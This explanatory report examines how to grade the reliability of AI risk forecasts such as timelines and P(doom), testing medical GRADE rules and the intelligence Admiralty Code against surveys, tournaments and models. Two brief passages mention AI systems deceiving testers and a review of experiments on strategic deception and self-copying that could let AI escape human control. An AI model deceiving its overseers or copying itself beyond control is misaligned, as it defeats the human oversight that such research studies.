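# Grading the reliability of forecasts and estimates used in AI risk arguments

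## AI risk estimates and what it means to grade them

An AI risk estimate is a number describing the future of artificial intelligence. It may be a date, such as the year in which machines will match people at most kinds of work, or a probability, such as the chance that AI will cause human extinction. People in the field call the dates timelines, and they call a person's probability of extinction or a comparable catastrophe their P(doom). Researchers, company heads and officials cite both when they argue about what to do. The estimates vary widely in quality, from summaries of the answers of more than a thousand specialists to one person's guess.

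Grading an estimate means rating how much people should rely on it, and keeping that rating separate from the estimate itself. Medical bodies do this for evidence about treatments, and intelligence services do it for reports from their informants. No such scheme is in general use for AI estimates, although several researchers have built parts of one.

### Where the numbers come from

Expert surveys put the same questions to many specialists and usually summarise the answers by the median, or middle, answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from autumn 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. A different subset of the same researchers was asked about every occupation instead of every task, and their combined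 forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or an equally permanent loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts judged the severity of AI risks across 24 categories.

Forecasting tournaments and platforms collect predictions from people who expect to be scored on them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular threats, and others were superforecasters, generalists who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments. On platforms such as Metaculus, questions stay open to the public and the combined forecast changes as people revise their predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence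 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It reports that the expected wait for AGI under Metaculus's definitions had shrunk from about fifty years to about five, counted from 2025.

Quantitative models compute a date from stated inputs. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model starts with a guess, based on the human brain, at how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. It then calculates when someone could afford that much, given trends in hardware prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms. Cotra's median date was 2050 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022. The tournament's organisers put the superforecasters' median guesses about those trends into the same model and got a date of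 around 2090 (*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*). By early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, models of this kind centred on the 2030s.

Trend extrapolation is a simpler method, in which a forecaster measures something repeatedly and extends the trend. For example, the non-profit METR measures the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes half the time. In December 2025 METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, above the exponential trend of earlier systems. If the trend continues, extending it gives a date when AI systems will complete half the time tasks that take a person a month.

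Estimates stated by individuals are the most quoted and the least documented. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is 10–20%, Yoshua Bengio's is 20%, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's is 10–25%.

### How far apart the numbers lie

In the 2022 tournament the median AI expert gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 3% chance, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The medians leave out most of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or higher and a quarter gave 0.25% or lower. Among the superforecasters, even the upper quartile was only 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability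 forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's estimates during four months of discussion, despite incentives to share the best arguments.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) starts from a study that found a wider gap. The study's "concerned" group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.25, and its "skeptical" group put it at 0.001, a 250-fold difference. The concerned participants gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction. The skeptics held that large changes tend to come slowly, and they doubted the usefulness of theoretical arguments with many steps. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what should count as evidence, which comparing probabilities cannot settle.

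The choice of respondents matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event, using a question adapted from Grace and colleagues. The median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers Grace and colleagues had surveyed. People who attend a talk on AI risk are hardly representative of any wider group, but the surveys also differed in other ways. The Harvard question added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development, its respondents chose a band instead of writing in a number, and more than two years of rapid AI progress separated the surveys.

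Some of the spread comes purely from wording, so two people with identical expectations can report different numbers. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include a permanent loss of human control, and many individual estimates have no end date.

### A probability and the evidence behind it

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0% to 100%, for how strongly to expect an event. When an event resembles many past cases, known as its reference class, people can estimate its probability by counting how often it happened in those cases. An insurer, for example, can estimate a driver's chance of crashing from crashes among similar drivers in the same city. Extinction through AI has no obvious reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor consider several candidates, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, and reject them all because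 they think none bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The concerned group in Lohn's example did consider animal extinctions relevant. Whoever is right, a probability of AI extinction is mostly a judgement, which may be based on a great deal of evidence and reasoning or almost none.

Two probability estimates can be equal and still deserve very different amounts of trust. If a coin has landed heads 500 times in a thousand tosses, the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%. If nobody has seen or tossed a second coin, which may be bent or have heads on both faces, there is no reason to favour either side, and the sensible estimate is again 50%. If we start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, the chance of heads after *h* heads in *n* tosses is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which gives exactly one half for both coins. If each coin then lands heads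 ten times in a row, the estimate for the well-tested coin rises to 511/1012, or 50.5%, while the estimate for the unknown coin rises to 11/12, or about 92%.

Lohn makes a similar point with a die when we have seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. A fair guess at the chance of rolling a star is one in three, the same as for a die with two stars on six known faces. But the guess for the partly seen die mixes randomness (which face will land up) with ignorance (what is on the hidden faces), and Lohn holds that ignorance dominates in questions about AI catastrophe. Lohn therefore wants experts to state how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, alongside the usual probability.

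A grade describes how strong the evidence for an estimate is. A low grade is no reason to lower the estimate, just as knowing nothing about a coin is no reason to put its chance of landing heads at 20%.

Three estimates of AI risk agree on 10%. Grace and colleagues asked 661 researchers about extinction through human inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the same figure as the P(doom) of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put a survey question on extinction to 241 language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and their median answer was also 10%. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, whereas human researchers' answers to the same question ran from 0% to 70%. The models'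 closer agreement does not make their estimate stronger. Kauk thinks they probably echo their training text, including published expert polls, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

A very small probability can also rest on strong evidence. A tail risk is a possible outcome with very low probability and very large consequences, and the standard example is a giant asteroid impact. Nobody has observed one, but astronomers can estimate how often they happen by extrapolating from records of thousands of small impacts, because impact frequency varies regularly with asteroid size. AI extinction would count as a tail risk at the superforecasters' 0.38% but not at the concerned group's 25%. Neither estimate is supported by the kind of evidence available for asteroids.

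Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about seven in ten occur. Checking calibration takes many questions with known answers, and AI forecasting has few. Sarma and colleagues count this lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The tournament has since supplied some, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no relation between accuracy on the first 38 settled questions and views on long-run risk.

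### What a grade is for

Ordinary readers could learn from a grade how much to rely on a number, whether to treat it like the odds of the well-tested coin or to use it for now and expect it to change. Journalists could use grades to distinguish a survey of hundreds of people from one person's opinion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists a survey result, a 14.4% chance of extinction within a century, above personal estimates as though they were all the same kind of figure. The 14.4% is a mean, pulled up by a minority of very high answers; the median answer to the same question was 5%. The reasons given for a grade would mention the choice of average. Policymakers have to defend their decisions to the people those decisions burden. Narayanan and Kapoor reject any use of these probabilities in policy, but they still want every forecast to come with an account of the process and evidence behind it,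 which a grade would summarize, so that officials can judge whether the forecast meets their threshold.

Four criteria matter for AI estimates: source and method, sample, track record, and incentives. Source and method covers who produced the number and how, including how much the source knows about the subject and how closely the question matches what one wants to know. A source's knowledge can be hard to judge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many who were highly skilled in machine learning had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Sample covers how many people answered, how they came to take part, and whether their opinions are independent. The Harvard audience and the 241 language models are weak on this criterion. Track record is how well a forecaster or method has scored on questions that have been settled.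 The team that consulted the 272 experts acknowledges that it chose specialists with no history of accurate prediction, whose probabilities may be less well calibrated than those of practised forecasters. Incentives are whatever the source stands to gain from a high or a low number. The head of an AI company may give a sincere P(doom), but the company's business still depends in part on how powerful and how safe people believe AI to be.

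Existing attempts cover parts of this, and the closest in aim is *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026). It reviews 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three raters independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues combined these ratings with the direction of each finding to derive labels ranging from "highly plausible" through "speculative" to "highly implausible".

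The assessment rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, a phrase that describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The rating was weak mostly because the test conditions were artificial; few of the studies found the properties absent. It rated autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it had pointed in opposite directions. These grades apply to a body of experiments, whereas an estimate such as "3% by 2100" comes from a forecaster or a group of forecasters. Such grades also age quickly. The assessment covers AI systems available up to mid-2025, which were already a generation old when it appeared.

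## How medicine grades evidence, and what its rules say about AI estimates

Medicine's main system for grading evidence is GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. More than 90 organisations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization, according to *Developing WHO guidelines* (2018). It is a natural starting point for grading AI risk estimates, and the simplest way to test whether it suits them is to apply its rules, unchanged, to one estimate.

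People who use GRADE rate a body of evidence, meaning all the studies that bear on one question, and they rate it separately for each outcome. The same trials can give strong evidence on deaths and weaker evidence on quality of life, because researchers can usually find out who died but may be unable to reach patients years later to ask how they feel.

### The rating procedure

The raters first decide what they want to be certain of. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of corticosteroids, a family of anti-inflammatory drugs, for pneumonia patients. The pooled trials showed 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies) from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If the raters want to know whether the drugs save any lives, they don't lower the rating, because the whole interval shows fewer deaths.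 If they think a treatment must save at least 10 lives per 1,000 to be worth having, they lower it, because the interval includes smaller benefits. With a threshold of 5, they would not lower it. A GRADE rating is therefore confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold the raters choose.

Study design sets the starting level. Randomised trials, which assign treatment by chance, start at high. Observational studies start at low, because patients who got a treatment may differ from those who didn't in ways that affect their health, and statistical adjustment may not remove the difference.

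From there the raters can take off one level, or two for a serious problem, for any of five reasons. One is risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies, such as letting doctors know which patients got the drug. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much this can matter with trials of corticosteroids, which shortened pneumonia patients' hospital stays by one day in three sound trials and by 4.4 days in six weaker ones. The reviewers relied on the sound trials, which were also much larger, so they did not need to lower the rating.

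Inconsistency means that studies disagree and nobody can explain why. Indirectness means that the studies don't match the question, for instance when they measured a stand-in such as blood pressure but the question was about strokes. Imprecision covers intervals that cross the line and studies with too few patients or events. The remaining reason is publication bias, when unwelcome results go unpublished. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator, the regulator judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, and 11 were published as if they were positive.

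Raters can also move observational evidence up. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists the three usual reasons: a large effect, a dose-response gradient (more exposure, more effect), and remaining biases that would all have shrunk the effect. *Core GRADE 4* keeps only the large effect and the gradient. The odds of sudden infant death are about 4.5 times as high for babies who sleep on their fronts as for babies who sleep on their backs. Other differences between families are unlikely to explain a gap that size, so the evidence moves up one level. Gradients are easier to misread. Several studies found that pancreatic cancer was more common among people who drank more coffee, but the real cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

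The raters finish by assigning the evidence one of four levels. The meanings below come from the GRADE Handbook, and the matching verbs come from the 2026 overview *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*.

| Level | What the raters assert about the true effect | How they word a finding |
|---|---|---|
| High | It lies close to the estimate | The treatment "reduces" the risk |
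| Moderate | It is probably close, but may be substantially different | "probably reduces" |
| Low | It may be substantially different | "may reduce" |
| Very low | It is likely to be substantially different | The effect is "very uncertain" |

### How well the ratings work

Trained raters agree with each other much more often when they use GRADE's rules than when they go by impression. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (2013), Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues asked 25 people to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Ten were students of research methods and fifteen were members of the group that develops GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of two raters working by impression was 0.31 for the students and 0.27 for the members, so expertise alone didn't help. With the rules, it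 rose to 0.66 and 0.72. Adding a third and fourth rater raised it further, but having pairs discuss their ratings to reach a consensus did not.

Agreement was worse in ordinary use. For *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) had two people independently grade each of three reviews from their own centre, on bronchiolitis in infants, torn shoulder tendons and pain after hip fracture. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.44 for the overall grade in the bronchiolitis review and 0.18 in the hip fracture review. Kappa was useless for the shoulder review because one rater gave every outcome the same overall grade, but the pair matched 58% of the time. All the raters had training or experience in systematic reviews. They agreed poorly about precision in all three reviews, partly because reviewers don't routinely decide in advance how large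 an effect must be to be worthwhile. They also disagreed about the bottom of the scale, as some thought that even a single study earned a "low" and that "very low" should mean no evidence at all.

Defenders of GRADE usually say its purpose is to make judgement visible, not to make scores identical. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews whose raters called a study high-risk after finding one, two or three flaws respectively. They think three is hard to justify but see no way to choose between one and two, because nobody knows how often a *risk* of bias produces actual bias. They want raters to state and justify their threshold. If one rater arrives at "low" and another at "moderate", and both have shown their steps, a reader can find the step where they disagreed and decide which rater to agree with. The same would be true of AI estimates.

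The GRADE group is now putting some of these judgements into software. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, an official tool built on decision rules for each domain, with humans overseeing the result. Its developers are still evaluating the first version. Software like this should make raters more consistent, but people still have to choose the thresholds.

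A high grade should mean that an estimate will hold up as new studies arrive, and agreement between graders would matter little if it didn't. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) tested this in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, a report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. They took 37 reports from Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews, in which the evidence had reached the top grade. They cut that evidence back to what existed at earlier dates, producing 160 partial bodies of evidence, and had professional reviewers at seven centres grade these. They then checked whether each early estimate held up as later studies were added.

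In an earlier survey, 208 experts had expected at least 86% of high-grade estimates to remain stable. Between 71% and 76% did, depending on the definition of "stable". The experts expected at most a third of the lowest-grade estimates to remain stable, but 54% did under the strictest definition. Gartlehner and colleagues also computed a C-index, which is the chance that a randomly chosen estimate that remained stable had a better grade than one that changed. Random grades would score 0.5, and the actual grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58.

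Those numbers may make GRADE look slightly worse than it is, because the early, low-graded estimates all came from questions that ended with high-grade evidence. Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues (2024), in *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, avoided this by following 150 Cochrane reviews of all grades through an update with new data. Of the 29 with high-certainty evidence, 27 (93.1%) kept the same direction of effect and the same statistical significance. The shares were 75.6% for moderate, 64.6% for low and 75.0% for very low certainty. High-certainty results were therefore the most stable, but the lower three grades were hard to tell apart.

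This matters for AI, where anyone applying the scale would use its lower grades almost exclusively. It also fits poorly with the Handbook's definition of "very low", which is that the true effect is *likely* to be substantially different from the estimate. In both studies, more than half of the lowest-graded results held up by the researchers' main measure.

### Models, prognoses and expert opinion

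The GRADE rules described so far are for treatments. AI estimates are mostly forecasts, and they come from models or expert judgment, so medicine's extensions of GRADE for those cases fit them better.

*GRADE Guidelines 30* (Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants at an international workshop agreed to judge a model's output on the same domains GRADE uses for other evidence, such as risk of bias and indirectness. The detailed methods were still in development, so reviewers have used their own rules. For *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening*, a review for a European Commission initiative, the team gave each model a starting rating equal to the lowest certainty among the bodies of evidence behind its main inputs.

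Cotra's biological anchors model would do badly under that rule. Its data on hardware prices may be good, but its guess based on the human brain sets the starting level, and better price data can't raise it. *Economic evaluation of physical activity mass media campaigns across the globe* used a gentler scheme, rating a model's reporting, inputs, credibility, outputs and directness separately as poor, fair or good before reaching an overall level. Under that scheme, a thoroughly documented AI timeline model would at least earn a separate "good" for its reporting.

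A prognosis is the likelihood of a future health outcome. Iorio, Spencer and colleagues (2015) extended GRADE to prognosis in *Use of GRADE for assessment of evidence about prognosis*, where observational evidence starts with a rating of high. Randomisation protects against mistaking a coincidence for a cause, but a forecaster doesn't need to know the cause as long as the pattern persists.

Evidence that starts with a high rating can still be downgraded. Van Remoortel, Scheers and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction modelling studies for medical usage rates in mass gatherings*, graded 16 models that forecast how many people at concerts, marathons and football matches will need medical help. The models drew on more than 1,700 events with a combined audience of over 48 million, but the rating of the evidence fell from high to low. When researchers applied two of the models in new settings, the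 forecasts ranged from 22% too high to 81% too low.

In 1979 a Canadian task force put expert opinion at the bottom of a ranking of evidence, and many rankings still have it there. Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman (2019), in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, argue that it doesn't belong in the ranking at all. If a surgeon reports operating on 100 patients with prostate cancer, none of whom died of it, that report is evidence, but the surgeon's view that the operation is effective is an opinion, which may rest on those 100 patients or on something else. They conclude that guideline writers should collect what experts have observed and grade that. Members of the group did so for a rare clotting disorder, using a structured form on which experts reported how many patients they had seen and how large the effects of treatments seemed. They graded the resulting evidence very low.

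Many guideline writers don't make the distinction. In 69 guidelines that used the term "expert opinion", 907 of 2,390 recommendations carried that label, and 91% of those had no stated reason for it, according to *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?*. Nagavci (2025) compared how medical societies understand the term and found five different bases for it, including clinical experience, indirect evidence and reasoning from mechanisms.

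By this standard, a P(doom) is an opinion, a conclusion whose evidence the reader usually can't see. For AI extinction, that evidence is mostly reasoning from mechanisms and from indirect cases. The corresponding evidence would be something like an engineer's report of having tested twenty models and caught three of them deceiving the testers. A survey of AI researchers could follow the clotting-disorder form and ask for such observations alongside the probability. The answers could then be graded as evidence, though the grade would still be low.

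### An AI extinction estimate under the unmodified rules

The estimate graded below is the median AI expert's 3% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. This choice favours AI estimates, because the question had a deadline and participants had months to argue about it. The grades are illustrations, since no GRADE panel has rated any such number.

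The rater first sets a threshold. Suppose an official wants to know whether the true chance of an event is above 1%. In medicine, the true effect is what an enormous, perfect trial would measure, but no trial can measure the chance of something that will happen once or never. A charitable rater can instead treat the true chance as the estimate that a careful forecaster with far better evidence would reach.

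The starting level depends on which rules the rater picks. Schünemann and colleagues would say that the 3% is an opinion and that there is nothing to rate. The 3% would start at low if rated as observational evidence about a treatment, and at high if rated as a prognosis. The test is most informative if the rater treats it as a prognosis.

*Risk of bias.* A sound prognostic study follows people long enough to see whether the outcome happens. Here nobody can know the outcome before 2100, so outcome data are missing for every participant, and the rater lowers the grade by at least one level.

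The evidence drops another level for *inconsistency*. The superforecasters' median was far below the experts', and discussion did not bring the groups together. The difference between the groups explains part of the variation in the estimates, but the experts also disagreed widely among themselves.

*Indirectness.* *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) discusses the antibody treatments for covid-19, which are a close parallel. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that the antibodies reduced deaths. After the omicron variants took over, laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised them poorly, and a guideline panel decided that the old trials were now only very indirect evidence. The tournament's forecasters had even less direct evidence than that panel. They knew the AI systems of 2022 and had precedents such as animal extinctions, but the question covered any system that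 people might build over the next 78 years. It is therefore fair to rate their forecasts down two levels.

*Imprecision.* The middle half of the experts' answers runs from 0.25% to 12%, which crosses the 1% line. That range measures how much the experts disagree, whereas a confidence interval around the median would shrink with every extra respondent. With enough respondents, the interval would no longer include 1%, even if none of them had learned anything new about AI. GRADE also requires checking whether the studies recorded enough events. AI has caused no extinctions, so the rating drops one more level.

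*Publication bias.* There is no sign that the organisers held back results, so the rater records the default, "undetected". An individual's publicly stated P(doom) would be more suspect, since people with striking numbers probably have more reason to announce them.

The deductions total five levels, but a rating can fall only three, from high to very low. The rater could remove any two of those levels and still finish at very low. Rating up wouldn't help, because *Core GRADE 4* allows it only for observational evidence that hasn't already lost a level.

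The rivals end in the same place.

| Estimate | Most generous start | What brings it down | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 | High, as a prognosis | No outcomes, conflict with the experts, future systems | Very low |
| Surveyed researchers' 5% or 10% | High, as a prognosis | The same, plus answers that change with the wording | Very low |
| Cotra's median date of 2040 | The level of its weakest main input | The guess from the human brain | Very low |
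| Yann LeCun's "below 0.01%" and Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9% | None, as bare opinions | No stated evidence to rate | Very low, if gradable at all |

A rater could give a narrow, short-range forecast, such as a year-ahead forecast of METR's task lengths, a "low" or even a "moderate" grade. But people mostly want the trend in order to estimate when human-level AI will arrive. For that purpose, task length is a stand-in, as blood pressure is for strokes, and stand-ins are the form of outcome mismatch that Guyatt and colleagues worry about most. Other methods also give very different dates, so an arrival date based on the trend gets the lowest grade.

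These low ratings are unsurprising, since the crowd-medicine forecasts reached only "low" with 1,700 observed events behind them. Ratings also cluster at the bottom in fields other than AI. *Non-randomised evaluations of strategies to increase participant retention in randomised controlled trials* (Elfeky, Gillies and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 14 studies of ways to stop people dropping out of trials. Each strategy had only one observational study behind it, and all the evidence was rated low or very low.

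### What would have to change

GRADE gives a tournament's median and Vitalik Buterin's 10% the same grade, "very low". One could argue that this is the right result, because the evidence for all these numbers is very weak by medical standards and officials should be told so plainly. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose any use of extinction probabilities in policy, might welcome it. But people still cite the numbers and choose between them. Guyatt and colleagues hold that deciding on even very low certainty evidence is better than deciding on none, and a reader who accepts that still needs to know which estimate to prefer.

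To separate stronger AI risk estimates from weaker ones, a scheme would need a different starting point from GRADE's, which is whether the researchers randomised, because the answer is the same for every AI risk estimate. It could start instead with whether the forecaster has a scored record or has published the reasoning. The deductions would also have to change, since all long-range AI forecasts lose levels because nobody has seen the outcome and the systems in question don't exist yet. Those facts belong in a standing warning on the whole field, so that the grade can depend on things that vary, such as how closely a survey's question matches the claim it is used to support. Imprecision would need a new definition too, so that a survey doesn't count as more precise just because it adds respondents who all draw on the same arguments.

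The medical evidence for adding levels at the bottom of the scale is poor. If results graded moderate, low and very low hold up about equally often, splitting "very low" into three would probably add no useful information. Djulbegovic and colleagues found a better pattern when they counted limitations instead of using the overall grade. Results stayed the same in about 93% of the reviews whose evidence had no limitations, roughly 75% of those with one, 68% with two and about 62% with three. The differences among the last three are modest, but the share falls with each added limitation. This pattern is a reason to publish the rating for each criterion as well as the total.

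A revised scale would also need its own labels. Someone who sees "high" beside a P(doom) will assume it means what it means for a drug, when it would only mean that the estimate is better made than other AI estimates. Someone would also have to check that estimates with higher grades turn out to be more accurate. Medical researchers could test GRADE against the results of later trials. No comparable results will arrive in time for extinction by 2100, so the check would have to use shorter-range AI forecasts made by the same people with the same methods.

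## How intelligence agencies grade sources and reports, and what their codes say about AI estimates

Intelligence officers judge claims about future events from sources with uneven records, and they can't run trials. In these respects, they are more like readers of AI forecasts than medical panels are. They grade at two stages. An officer who collects a report attaches a code for how reliable the source is and how well the information fits what the service already knows. Analysts later combine many reports into an assessment and describe its conclusions with a probability word and sometimes a level of confidence.

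### The Admiralty Code

The Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty developed the code for individual reports during the Second World War, and NATO forces use it today. The code grades the source's reliability with a letter from A to F and the information's credibility with a digit from 1 to 6. The table condenses the definitions from military doctrine given in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024).

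| Letter | Source | Digit | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: no doubts, always right so far | 1 | Confirmed by independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, mostly right | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but consistent with other information |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubts, has been right before | 3 | Possibly true: agrees with some other information |
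| D | Not usually reliable: serious doubts, has been right before | 4 | Doubtfully true: possible, with nothing else on the subject |
| E | Unreliable: a history of being wrong | 5 | Improbable: other information contradicts it |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

A report coded B2 comes from a source who has usually been right, and it fits what the officer already knows but has not been confirmed. A report coded A5 comes from a source who has always been right, but it contradicts other information. A report coded E1 comes from a source with a history of false reports, but independent sources have confirmed it.

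NATO doctrine tells officers to judge the two characters independently. An officer who trusts an informant may be inclined to believe whatever the informant reports, and the code would then record the same judgement twice. If the officer judges them separately, a later analyst can see that a trusted source has reported something odd, which may be the most useful information in the file. The analyst is often not the officer who assigned the code, so the system works only if both interpret the characters the same way.

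### What happens when people use it

In 1968 the US army researchers Baker, McKendry and Mace studied the codes that two American intelligence corps had assigned during field exercises. By Icard's account, 608 of the 695 codes (87%) paired matching grades, such as A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone made up 518 of them, and 21 of the 36 possible codes never appeared. Some clustering is reasonable, since good sources tend to report true things. But anyone who guessed B2 without reading the report would have matched the officer's code about three times in four, so the code added very little information.

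Training and checklists did not fix this. Baker and Mace later compared codes assigned by officers on an intelligence course with the instructors' answers. The officers differed from the instructors about 15% of the time when grading the source and 49% of the time when grading the information, and a flow chart of simple questions did not improve the results.

The most thorough early test, Samet's *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (1975), used 37 US army captains near the end of an intelligence course. In one task they saw half of a code and estimated the probability of each possible value of the other half. Ten captains followed doctrine and treated the halves as unrelated. The other 27 expected the halves to match, so that a report from a C source would most probably be rated 3. When Samet asked directly, 24 of the 37 said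 they could not truly judge source and report separately.

The captains also estimated the probability that their camp would be attacked the next day, for each of the 25 codes from A1 to E5. Their average was 96% for A1, 81% for B2, 60% for C3 and 14% for E5. The credibility of the information affected their estimates much more than the reliability of the source. They gave E1 75% and A5 only 38%. Lowering credibility by one step had about the same effect as lowering reliability by two.

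In another task, each captain chose between two reports with different codes, such as A3 and C1, one predicting an attack on camp X and the other on camp Y. Samet compared these choices with the probabilities the same captain had given the codes. In a third of cases, the captain had given the chosen code a lower probability than the rejected one, or the same. The captains agreed closely on the order of the codes, but much less on the probability they gave each rating. Their figures for a report from a "fairly reliable" source ran from 40% to 80%. If AI estimates carried letter grades, readers would probably also agree about which grade was better but disagree about how much better.

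Two more recent experiments tested the code on 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each person used 100-point scales to rate the accuracy, informativeness and trustworthiness of information labelled with six different codes, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered every question except the one on trustworthiness twice, so that the researchers could measure how consistent each person's judgements were.

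The analysts were steadiest on half-matching codes such as A3 and C1, and least steady on codes whose halves agree, such as A1 and E5. The researchers had expected people to be steadier on matching codes than on clashing ones such as A5 and E1, because an earlier and smaller study by the psychologist David Mandel and colleagues had found this. Members of the public were steadier on half-matching codes than on clashing ones, and showed no other clear difference. The scoring rule explains much of the disagreement between the studies. The earlier rule tended to give small errors to answers near the ends of the scale, where answers for A1 and E5 fall. The new rule penalises extreme answers mildly, so it may make the matching codes look a little worse than they are. A reanalysis of the earlier data compared C3 with A5 and E1, which all draw answers near the middle. People were steadier on C3 than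 on E1, but not clearly steadier on C3 than on A5, so it is still unsettled whether clashing codes confuse people.

Other results were clearer. The public answered much as the analysts did, although 62% of the analysts already knew the scales, compared with 13% of the public. When judging accuracy, both groups mostly gave the letter and the digit equal weight, unlike Samet's captains, who had a concrete report of an attack to think about. When asked how *trustworthy* the information was, both groups gave more weight to the source. Readers therefore interpret the same code differently depending on the question they have in mind, and a grade for AI estimates would need to specify its question as exactly as GRADE raters specify a threshold.

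Several researchers want to change the system. Samet proposed giving each report a single number, the likelihood that it is true, based on everything known about it, including the source's record. Of the 37 captains, 21 also preferred a single scale. Daniel Irwin and Mandel recommend replacing the codes with numeric probabilities that the information is accurate, which officers would revise as more information came in. Icard would keep both characters but combine them by a set rule, starting with the information's credibility and then adjusting it for the source.

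A single number works for a report such as "the camp will be attacked", because the reader only wants to know whether it is true. It works badly for an estimate that is already a probability, so AI estimates need a grade that is kept separate from the number. If a reader half trusts a forecaster who gives AI extinction a 3% chance, adjusting the number for that doubt would produce another probability, perhaps 2% or 5%, with no record of how much evidence supported it.

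### Probability words and confidence levels

Finished intelligence assessments are supposed to separate how likely an event is from how confident the analysts are in their judgement. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysts across the agencies, makes this distinction and provides a fixed list of probability words. Confidence depends on the quality of the sources and reasoning, and analysts usually state it as high, moderate or low. For example, they might judge it "likely" that a country will test a missile this year, but with "low confidence" because the judgement depends on one new informant. British analysts use a similar list of probability words, the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

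| US directive | Probability | UK yardstick | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

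US intelligence agencies use "unlikely" for a 25-point range of probabilities, while UK agencies use it for a 10-point range. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) note in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that lists that define these terms vary greatly between organisations and that researchers have tested few of them. Without a list, people agree even less. Icard cites a study by Johnson in which officers interpreted "probable" as anything from 10% to 99%.

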